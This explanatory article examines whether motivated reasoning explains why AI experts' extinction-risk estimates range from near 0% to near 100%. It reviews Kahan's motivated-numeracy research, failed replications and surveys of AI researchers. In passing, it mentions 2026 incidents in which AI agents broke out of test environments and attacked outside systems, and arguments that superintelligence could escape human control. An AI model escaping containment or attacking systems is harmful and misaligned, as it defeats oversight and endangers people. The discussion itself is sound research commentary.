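# Motivated reasoning and polarisation among AI risk forecasters and safety experts

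## What does it mean to call AI risk experts polarised or motivated?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Many of them state this probability as a percentage, a risk estimate that people in the field often call p(doom). Published estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%, with experienced computer scientists at both ends.

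Some of the people involved explain the range of estimates by accusing the other side of believing what suits it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning and have studied it for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. Judging whether the accusation is fair requires knowing what the estimates refer to, who gives them, and what would distinguish motivated reasoning from ordinary disagreement.

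### The range of published estimates

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta, is near the bottom of the range of estimates. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024, put his estimate below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a looser figure, below 1%, from a 2023 post by LeCun. His position seems to have changed little since. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted him calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and on 1 October Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he is not worried "at all".

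Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, has the highest estimate, though the exact figure varies by source. Field gives 99%, from a 2024 post. TechRadar gave 99.999999% in April 2024, Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us* (2024) gave 99.9% that June, and Axios gave 99.99% in September 2026. Humanity's chance of survival is one in a hundred at 99% but one in a hundred million at 99.999999%. Some of the nines may not be Yampolskiy's own. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the phrase "99.99 and many more nines" comes from the host's introduction. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilisation, Yampolskiy first asked about the timeframe, and they settled on a hundred years.

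Other well-known estimates fall between the two. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported one from a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) reprints several older ones.

| Person | Estimate | Event and period | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity; no period given | April 2024 | TechRadar |
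| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | April 2024 | TechRadar |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | September 2026 | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome"; no period given | Reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project | 70% | "AI doom"; no period given | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
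| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% | Human extinction; no period given | June 2024 | Business Insider |

Experts who estimate the probability of "doom" are not all answering the same question. As Axios points out, some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The period they consider matters at least as much. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes research in which even sceptics of AI risk gave a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome within 1,000 years. Part of the range of published estimates therefore reflects differences in the question, and nobody can tell how much without asking everyone the same one.

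### Who the experts are

The evidence concerns four groups. Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data. AI safety researchers study how such systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, who may know little about AI. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of a subject, which may be AI or another risk, such as nuclear war or pandemics.

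Headline figures depend on which group was asked. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity's survival, AI domain experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours. The label "AI expert" also covers very different people. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and only 9% were safety researchers, so an average over that sample mostly reflects the views of academics.

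### Disagreement, polarisation, extremity and confidence

Commentators often use "polarised" for any group whose members hold very different views. That runs together four things that need separate measurements.

Disagreement is the distance between people's views at one time. Views polarise when that distance grows over time, or after people see the same evidence. Extremity is how far one person's estimate lies from a stated reference point, in either direction. Confidence is how sure a person is of their own estimate. The more confident they are, the narrower the range of other estimates they would accept as reasonable.

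Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same question before and after reading the same report, and the reference point is 5%.

| Ana, before and after | Ben, before and after | Range each accepts as reasonable | What is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 90% | 90%, then 90% | 30% to 99% | Extremity alone |
| 5%, then 5% | 5%, then 5% | 4% to 6% | Confidence alone |
| 2%, then 2% | 12%, then 12% | 0.5% to 40% | Disagreement without polarisation |
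| 4%, then 2% | 6%, then 12% | 0.5% to 40% | Polarisation, with both still fairly near 5% |

The four are not fully independent. Two people who disagree cannot both match the reference point, and people who have polarised must end up disagreeing. But a single survey can only establish disagreement, however widely the answers vary. The gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy also shows only disagreement. It was enormous in both 2024 and 2026 and, as far as press quotations can show, stable.

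Whether an estimate is extreme depends on whose estimates it is compared with. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% is typical of the AI experts in the forecasting tournament, but that figure is about eight times the typical superforecaster's.

How confident someone is in an estimate is separate from how extreme the estimate is. The two are easy to confuse because a probability near 0% or 100% already expresses near-certainty about the event, but a person can hold a middling number firmly or an extreme one loosely. Hinton and Kokotajlo differ both in their estimates and in how open they are to other people's. Hinton's more recent figure is 10–20%, and he told CNN, in remarks that Axios quoted, that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Kokotajlo gave 70% and added that people below about 20% were being "very unreasonable".

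Percentages are an awkward scale for measuring these distances because they squash together the very small probabilities that many experts give. Researchers often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. An estimate of 1% has log-odds of ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, while 50% has log-odds of zero and 99% has about +4.6. On this scale the step from 0.01% to 1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 99%, although the first is less than 1 percentage point and the second is 49. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that expert estimates in a 2022 survey were spread roughly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale, which is almost the same as log-odds for small probabilities. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so researchers have to decide how to handle them.

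Log-odds also help to avoid false findings of polarisation. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds if they agree on how strongly it points to a catastrophe. Suppose two people, at 1% and 50%, both learn something that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. They should move to about 9% and 91%. The gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 82, even though they interpreted the evidence identically and their distance in log-odds has not changed.

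### What counts as motivated reasoning

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished two kinds of goal that people bring to a question in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda counted reasoning driven by either goal as motivated, but psychologists now usually reserve the term for cases in which directional goals dominate, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. A person can have both goals at once, and Hutmacher and colleagues find it more convincing to treat them as separate than as two ends of one scale.

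Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They are biased in how they build the case, because they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion without realising that they also know things that would support the opposite one. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than of their failures. AI experts could be biased in the same way even if everything they remembered was true. A safety researcher who wanted the risk to be high might readily remember every AI agent that broke out of a test environment, and a company scientist who wanted it to be low might remember every failed prediction of disaster.

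Accuracy goals tend to have the opposite effect. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and anchored less on initial numbers when estimating probabilities. In the experiments that varied when people learned they would have to justify their judgements, this helped only if they knew before they saw the information. In one study, however, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did, and their judgements got worse.

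Motivated reasoning is a claim about how a person reached a view, and the view alone is poor evidence for it. An extreme estimate can follow from a short argument. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since the software would have to work on the first try and then stay free of bugs for a century or more. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a fatal failure were 5% every year, the chance of getting through a hundred years would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, which puts the risk above 99%. One can reject the 5%, but a person who accepts it can reach that estimate without wanting a catastrophe or wanting to be proved right about one. LeCun's near-zero estimate follows just as easily from his premises. He told Forlini that the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside systems, came from badly designed test environments and were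 "totally preventable". Someone who expects every future fault to be equally preventable will give a very low number.

Being wrong does not show motivated reasoning either. People can be wrong because they lack information or use a poor method, and Kunda cites several biases that persisted when experimenters urged or paid people to be accurate. A motivated reasoner can happen to be right. For human extinction, there is also no outcome to check the estimates against.

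The most common accusation is that experts have a stake in what they say about AI risk. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In Fortune (2026) he said that chief executives who warn of mass job losses have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". LeCun has faced the same accusation. When he was Meta's chief scientist and dismissed the threat from AI, PC Gamer called it the attitude to expect from a company with so much at stake in AI.

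Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't prove motivated reasoning, since nearly everyone in the debate has one. In the 1970s, critics of the early research on self-serving beliefs argued that people may draw convenient conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, and Kunda takes this argument seriously. For example, someone who already thinks that AI will be enormously powerful has a good reason both to start an AI company and to worry about the result. The absence of a financial interest doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, left two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. That weakens the suggestion that he spoke for money.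 But Kunda counts any wish about the outcome as a possible motive, and people also want to stay consistent or keep the respect of their colleagues.

Need for closure, the desire for a firm answer and aversion to ambiguity, is a separate motive that varies between people and situations. Someone with a high need for closure wants an answer of some kind, rather than the particular answer that someone with a directional goal wants, and may stop looking once they have one. No published study appears to have measured need for closure among AI risk forecasters.

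### Four explanations for the disagreement

The simplest explanation for experts' disagreement is that they know different things. Machine-learning researchers may never have read the arguments about AI safety, and safety researchers may know less about how current systems work. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. If experts disagree for this reason, their views should converge when they share what they know, and the best-informed members of each group should disagree least.

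Expertise may instead help people defend views they already favour. If people can believe what they want only when they can justify it, those who know more should be able to justify more. This reverses the prediction, so that among people who lean in different directions, the most knowledgeable should be furthest apart. They should also find more faults in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence of the same quality. This is the only one of the four explanations that requires motivated reasoning.

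People may also choose careers that fit views they already held. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the survey through an AI safety fellowship, and few people would probably apply to one without already thinking the risk was serious. If this explains the gap between the groups, the gap should exist before their members acquire any expertise, and further years in the field should add little to it.

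Finally, experts may read the same evidence through different background assumptions. According to 80,000 Hours, sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's work tended to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient, while the more concerned experts expected abrupt shifts. Field describes a similar division between people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. If such assumptions cause the disagreement, it should persist after experts have shared all their information, and their views on these broader questions should predict their risk estimates better than their knowledge does. The same news could raise one person's estimate and lower another's without either of them wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

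Several of these can be true at once, and everyday observations rarely separate them. The Next Web reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that more senior people at AI developers are generally more concerned. Senior staff may know more, they may have had longer to build a case for a view they are attached to, or the people who were never worried may have gone to work somewhere else. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the same people thought before they joined.

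## Does knowledge make people more extreme on other contested risks?

For more than a decade, psychologists have tested whether expertise helps people defend views they already favour. They have mostly studied the American public, on subjects such as climate change, gun control and evolution. The early studies supported the idea, but several later ones did not.

### How skill could widen a disagreement

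The best-known version of the idea comes from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues. They argue that people's answers to some factual questions become signs of which group they belong to, and that people then tend to interpret evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's. They call this identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning in which the directional goal is to stay in good standing with the group.

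Reasoning like this can make sense for an individual. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change and an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both risk losing their colleagues' goodwill. Neither person's beliefs can change the climate, so being wrong does them almost no harm, but disagreeing with their friends may harm them a lot.

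People can learn what their group thinks without scientific training. Training becomes useful when evidence seems to contradict the group's view, because a skilled person is more likely to find a flaw in the evidence or a more convenient reading of it. The gap between opposing groups should then widen as skill rises. If people disagree only because many of them can't follow the evidence, the gap should narrow instead.

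*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) stresses that few questions become badges of group identity. Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phones cause harmful radiation, and Kahan and his colleagues expect better reasoners to be more accurate on such questions. Whether AI risk has become a badge among researchers is unclear. LeCun's complaint that people in AI safety have an agenda suggests that he sees a rival camp, but it does not show that he distorts evidence to oppose it.

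### Science knowledge and the gap between groups

For the 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested participants' knowledge of basic science and their numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers). They used questions about values to identify two opposed groups. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and social rank and dislike collective interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and collective provision.

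Knowledge by itself made almost no difference to concern about climate change. Concern fell very slightly as science literacy (a correlation of −0.05) and numeracy (−0.09) rose. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, told a reporter that less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 of 22 questions correctly, compared with 12.3 for more concerned people. Values mattered far more. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4.

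The study became famous for finding that concern rose with scores on the combined test of science literacy and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the people who scored highest. Their views on nuclear power were also furthest apart among the highest scorers.

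These correlations are tiny. Test scores account for about 0.6% of the variation in one group and 1.4% in the other (the squares of the correlations). The groups were far apart even among people who knew little science, and only slightly further apart among those who knew more. Kahan and his colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so what they call polarisation is strictly disagreement at one point in time.

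Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked whether the pattern held on other subjects. They used the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, to test whether the gap between liberals and conservatives on each of six topics was wider among people with more general education, more science education or better scores on a science quiz. Because they ran many tests, they counted only results that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

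| Topic | Respondents | Wider political gap with general education | With science education | With science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified foods | 835 | No | No | No |

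The last two rows matter most for AI. Nanotechnology and genetically modified food both caused public controversy, yet knowledgeable liberals and conservatives were no further apart on them than less knowledgeable ones. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that these topics had not become part of America's larger political and religious conflicts. Religious people did view nanotechnology less favourably, but that gap did not grow with education. Knowledge seems to go with wider disagreement only once people can tell which answer their side holds. A survey of other topics can't show whether AI risk in the 2020s resembles climate change or nanotechnology.

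For two of the topics, the survey also tested knowledge of the subject itself, which is closer to what people mean by expertise than general science knowledge is. It tested knowledge of nanotechnology and, for climate change, knowledge of the polar regions. Greater knowledge was not associated with a wider gap on either topic. This is weak evidence, since the polar test had only five questions and the climate analysis only 141 respondents, but it does not support the idea that experts on a subject will be the most divided about it.

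Even where the pattern is clear, motivated reasoning is only one possible cause. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would make their views more extreme even if they had no wish to reach a particular answer. As evidence, they cite earlier surveys in which people who merely thought they knew a lot about a subject showed the same widening gap. Educated people may also know more about what their party or church thinks, and so be more likely to repeat it.

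Studies outside the United States have produced mixed results. Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022), in *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, surveyed residents of Trento in northern Italy about immigration. Views differed according to people's values among those who scored high in numeracy, economics and science, but not among those who scored low. Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, studied 12,490 people in 17 countries and found no strong evidence that the link between analytic thinking and COVID-19 precautions depended on politics. They found little political division over the precautions, so skilled reasoners may have had no group position to defend.

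*Contested science* comes closer to measuring polarisation in the strict sense, because it compares people's beliefs before and after they saw evidence. Only 11.9% of participants moved to a more extreme version of their original view on climate change, and 8.76% did so on nanotechnology. People with better insight into how they interpreted the evidence were less likely to become more extreme. If this also holds for AI experts, their ability to judge their own reasoning may matter more than how much they know.

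### The skin-cream experiment

Surveys can't separate the effect of a motive from the effects of everything else that comes with education. In the 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that presented the same numbers to some participants as data on a politically neutral topic and to others as data on a politically contested one. They called the result they predicted "motivated numeracy".

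The participants were 1,111 American adults, who first took a numeracy test. Some of them then read about a trial of a new skin cream, in which patients with a rash either used the cream or went without it for two weeks. A table listed how many in each group got better or worse. Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't. The table below shows the counts from one version, with the last two columns added here.

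| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The cream appears to do harm. About 75% of the patients who used it recovered (223 of 298), compared with about 84% of those who did not (107 of 128).

Most people don't calculate these rates. One common shortcut is to look only at the patients who used the cream and notice that far more got better (223) than got worse (75). But rashes might usually clear up by themselves. Another is to compare the number of recoveries in the two groups, 223 against 107, even though more than twice as many patients used the cream. Both shortcuts lead people to conclude that the cream works, and Kahan and his colleagues chose the numbers so that this conclusion would be wrong.

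Other participants saw the same counts with the column headings swapped, so that 223 of the patients who used the cream got worse and 75 got better. In this version the cream helps, because 25% of its users recovered compared with 16% of patients who didn't use it, but the shortcuts suggest it does harm.

The remaining participants saw the same table with different labels. The rows compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public with cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had a fall or a rise in crime. In one version, the correct answer was that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one. The tempting answer was that bans reduce crime, because crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75. A liberal Democrat would probably welcome the tempting answer and a conservative Republican the correct one. Swapping the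 headings reverses which answer each would welcome.

Across all the versions of the problem, 59% of participants got it wrong. Numerate people did much better than others in the skin-cream versions, where 75% of those at or above the 90th percentile on the numeracy test were right, compared with 48% of everyone in the top half. Liberals and conservatives performed about equally well.

In the gun-control versions, only 57% of the most numerate participants were right. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely people were to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it went against them. The difference was 25 percentage points for participants with a low numeracy score (three questions right) and 45 points for those with a high score (seven right).

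Kahan and his colleagues' explanation is that numerate people use their skill selectively. People who like the answer they see at a glance have no reason to check it, however good they are with numbers. If they dislike the answer, they have a reason to check, but only numerate people are likely to find the correct one by doing so. Numerate people on opposite sides would therefore end up further apart than people without the skill.

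The extra 20 points among the highly numerate had a margin of error of plus or minus 16, so the true figure could plausibly have been anything from 4 to 36. The experiment also tested only one political issue in one country. Other researchers needed to repeat it before anyone could rely on the result.

### Failed replications

Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure to reproduce the motivated numeracy effect. They were testing a way to reduce bias and mentioned the result in a conference paper. A 2017 guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

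That objection is harder to make against *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), in which Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most interesting result. They did not find that political bias grew with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reached the same conclusion in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). Researchers draw a probability sample at random from the population, which makes it more representative than a panel of volunteers.

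Politics may still affect how people read a table, but the result linking that bias to skill is missing. That link would make experts especially prone to the bias. The survey findings still stand because they concern what people believe, not how they read a table. But without the experiment, they are much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, since confidence or familiarity with a party's position could explain them equally well.

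There is also evidence that more reflective people look for better information. Justwan and Baumgaertner (2025), in *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, asked Americans to evaluate a reform of cash bail and let them choose which information to see. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to collect all the numbers needed for a proper comparison, and they consulted a broader range of sources. They did not look only for support for their own views, though they could still have misread what they collected.

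### Prior beliefs and motives

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised an objection that would apply even if every replication had succeeded. Liberals and conservatives differ in their loyalties and also in their beliefs about whether gun control works, so an experiment that sorts people by politics also sorts them by those beliefs. If the two groups then treat the evidence differently, either the loyalties or the beliefs could explain the difference.

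Beliefs about guns can reasonably affect how carefully a person checks a problem of the skin-cream type, even though the question is about what the table shows and the arithmetic is the same whatever they believe. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill for two coffees and gets £90 will add it up again, but will probably accept a total of £9. They check the £90 total because it is more likely to be a mistake, not because they want a lower bill. A liberal who has read several studies in favour of gun control might check a table that seems to contradict those studies for the same reason.

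In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's prior factual beliefs about the issue as well as their politics, and separated the effects of the two statistically. Political identity still had a separate effect, but it was no larger among more sophisticated thinkers. The effect of prior beliefs tended to be larger among them. This suggests that sophisticated thinkers rely more on what they already believe, which can widen a disagreement even without group loyalty. Bayesian models of polarisation even allow two people with different background assumptions to move apart on the same evidence.

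The objection weakens one possible test of AI experts, which is whether they scrutinise unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. For most people unwelcome evidence is also unexpected, and an expert who examines unexpected results more closely may be doing what a careful scientist should. The test only works on people whose wishes and expectations differ, such as a safety researcher who expects a catastrophe and badly wants to be wrong. If that researcher scrutinised reassuring evidence most, expectation would be a better explanation than hope, although a wish to agree with colleagues could have the same effect.

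### Whether professionals reason differently

These participants were all members of the public who had no training in the question they were asked and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Kahan and a different group of colleagues tested professionals in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), an experiment with American judges, lawyers, law students and lay people.

Participants had to decide how a law applied to a set of facts. In one case, people were charged with littering after leaving water containers in a desert nature reserve. In some versions they belonged to a group that helped migrants cross the border, and in others they were workers building a border fence. The legal question was the same, but participants' values might make them more sympathetic to one set of defendants.

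Lay people's decisions varied with their values, as identity-protective cognition would predict, and law students showed nearly as much bias. The judges and lawyers showed little, and interpreted the law in much the same way whoever the defendants were. But on subjects outside the law, such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, the judges divided along the same lines as the public.

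Kahan and his colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect against bias, but only in legal reasoning. Selection could also contribute, since people who become judges may have differed from their classmates from the start. The students' results suggest that an interest in law or a talent for it is not enough to prevent bias. Either way, the experiment contradicts the simple prediction that the most expert people will be the most biased.

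Professional knowledge does not always bring this protection. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites work by Lee and colleagues finding that government officials had more accurate factual beliefs than ordinary citizens, but that on some issues their beliefs followed their party's position more closely. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts also found large differences among people with similar credentials. Judges plausibly differ because they share an agreed legal method. They have to explain their decisions in terms that other judges accept, and higher courts can overturn those decisions.

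AI experts fall somewhere between these cases. A machine-learning researcher reading the results of an experiment has strong professional habits to rely on, and colleagues who will notice an error. But the chance of human extinction by 2100 depends on how governments, companies and armies will behave as well as on how AI systems work, and no profession has an accepted method for combining all that into one number. A researcher who is as impartial as a judge about the experiment could therefore still be as partisan as anyone else about the forecast.

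### Motivated reasoning about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, applied the same kind of experiment to AI. They ran two studies of German adults, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants. Each participant read tables that compared two ways of doing a job and decided which performed better. The jobs were processing applications for parking permits, driving a car safely, and predicting whether a prisoner would commit another serious crime after release. The car table used the same four counts as the skin-cream table above.

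Some participants saw tables comparing AI with a human or a conventional car. Others saw the same figures with neutral labels, such as "Automobile A" and "Automobile B". Hemesath and Tepe had already measured everyone's attitudes to AI. Those attitudes should not affect answers about the neutral tables, so any effect that appeared only when the table mentioned AI would be evidence of bias.

For parking permits, participants whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than participants who saw neutral labels. Those whose attitudes strongly conflicted with the correct answer were more than 20 points less likely to choose it than the neutral group. The results for self-driving cars were similar. In the prison case, participants did worse than the neutral group when the correct answer conflicted with their attitudes, but no better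 when it agreed with them.

Wanting stricter regulation of AI had much less influence. It clearly affected answers only in the prison case, where participants were up to 15 percentage points less likely to find a correct answer that conflicted with their preference. General feelings about the technology seem to matter more than political opinions about it, at least in Germany at that time. The effects did not differ substantially by level of education. Hemesath and Tepe warn that their samples were too small to compare such groups reliably, but the result fits the failed replications better than the original claim about skill.

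The objection about prior beliefs applies here too. The attitude questionnaire covered emotions, such as whether people found AI sinister, as well as beliefs about how useful AI is and how prone it is to errors. Someone who thinks AI systems make many mistakes will be surprised by a table showing them outperforming people, and may examine it differently for that reason alone. Hemesath and Tepe did not separate these beliefs from a wish to see AI succeed or fail.

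Even so, the experiments show that people can misread simple figures about AI in the direction of their existing attitudes, even with something as mundane as a parking permit. AI experts also have attitudes to AI, usually stronger ones, so it would be rash to assume they don't make the same mistake.

We can't estimate the size of any such bias among experts from a sample of the public. In the skin-cream experiment, "high numeracy" meant seven correct answers on a short test that most machine-learning researchers would find easy. Comparing people who can calculate a percentage with people who can't reveals little about the difference between a competent AI researcher and an outstanding one. The judges' results suggest that professional training may reduce bias on some questions, but the German studies didn't select participants for such training.

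Experts also face different incentives. Kahan's argument depends on the fact that an ordinary citizen's belief about climate change has no effect on the climate. A senior researcher at an AI company may influence which systems it releases, which is a reason to care about being right. But they also have a reason to defend a particular view of the risk if their job, reputation or friendships depend on it. The public has little experience of either pressure, so studies of the public can't show which is stronger.

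The task also differs. Each table in the experiments has a correct answer, so researchers can identify bias when people's errors consistently lean in one direction. Risk estimates can't be checked this way, so researchers who want to know whether expertise distorts them have to compare the views of AI experts who know different amounts.

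## Do AI researchers who know more hold more extreme views of the risk?

The research group AI Impacts has collected much of the available data on what AI researchers think of the risk. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, according to its *FAQ*. The surveys show how widely these researchers disagree, but only roughly measure what each person knows. In two much smaller studies, researchers asked 111 AI experts and 89 people at a public talk how familiar they were with the arguments about AI risk.

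### The spread of estimates among published researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered each $50 to take part. The 2,778 people who took part were 15% of those they reached. They asked about half of these participants for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit.

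The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, which adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The upper half must account for at least the other 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27%.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the same answers to compare them with those of AI systems. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%. At least one researcher in twenty, or about 65 people, therefore put the risk at 70% or more, and at least as many put it at zero, so Yampolskiy and LeCun hold unusual views but are not alone in them.

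Comparing the mean with the median reveals only the pessimistic tail. An answer of 0.1% is less than five percentage points below the median, so it hardly lowers the mean. In log-odds, however, 0.1% and 70% are almost equally extreme, at about 4.0 below the median and 3.8 above it. Finding out whether experts hold extreme views therefore requires looking for confident sceptics as well as confident pessimists.

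Some of the high estimates also depend on the format of the question. Grace and colleagues asked everyone in the survey to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The assumption about machines should, if anything, have raised the estimates. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes probably lowered the highest ones, so some of the people who gave very high estimates may not hold an extreme view very firmly.

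AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same general question. About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them.

The median could have doubled because of a small change in opinion. Few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when slightly more than half of respondents give at least 10%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, that share was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The two surveys also drew on different people, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

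### Thought, seniority and inside knowledge

Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This counts against the idea that the most pessimistic estimates came mainly from people who had never considered the question and picked a large round number. If that were so, those who had thought most about the risk should have given lower estimates than the rest.

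Time spent thinking about the risk is not the same as knowledge of it, though. People who find the risk alarming have a reason to keep thinking about it, while people who find it silly will soon stop. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people.

Seniority, a more conventional sign of expertise, had little effect on the probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. Researchers with more citations or more years in the field also did not give significantly different dates for when machines would outperform people at every task. General experience in AI research therefore does not seem to push people strongly towards either extreme.

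The surveys have the weakest coverage of the people who may know most about the newest systems. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023 and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

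Interviews with company researchers show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they can't show whether those people are typical of their colleagues. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

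The highest estimates sometimes come from people who don't build AI systems. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely an AI catastrophe was before 2050. The most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The poll was too small to compare one field with another.

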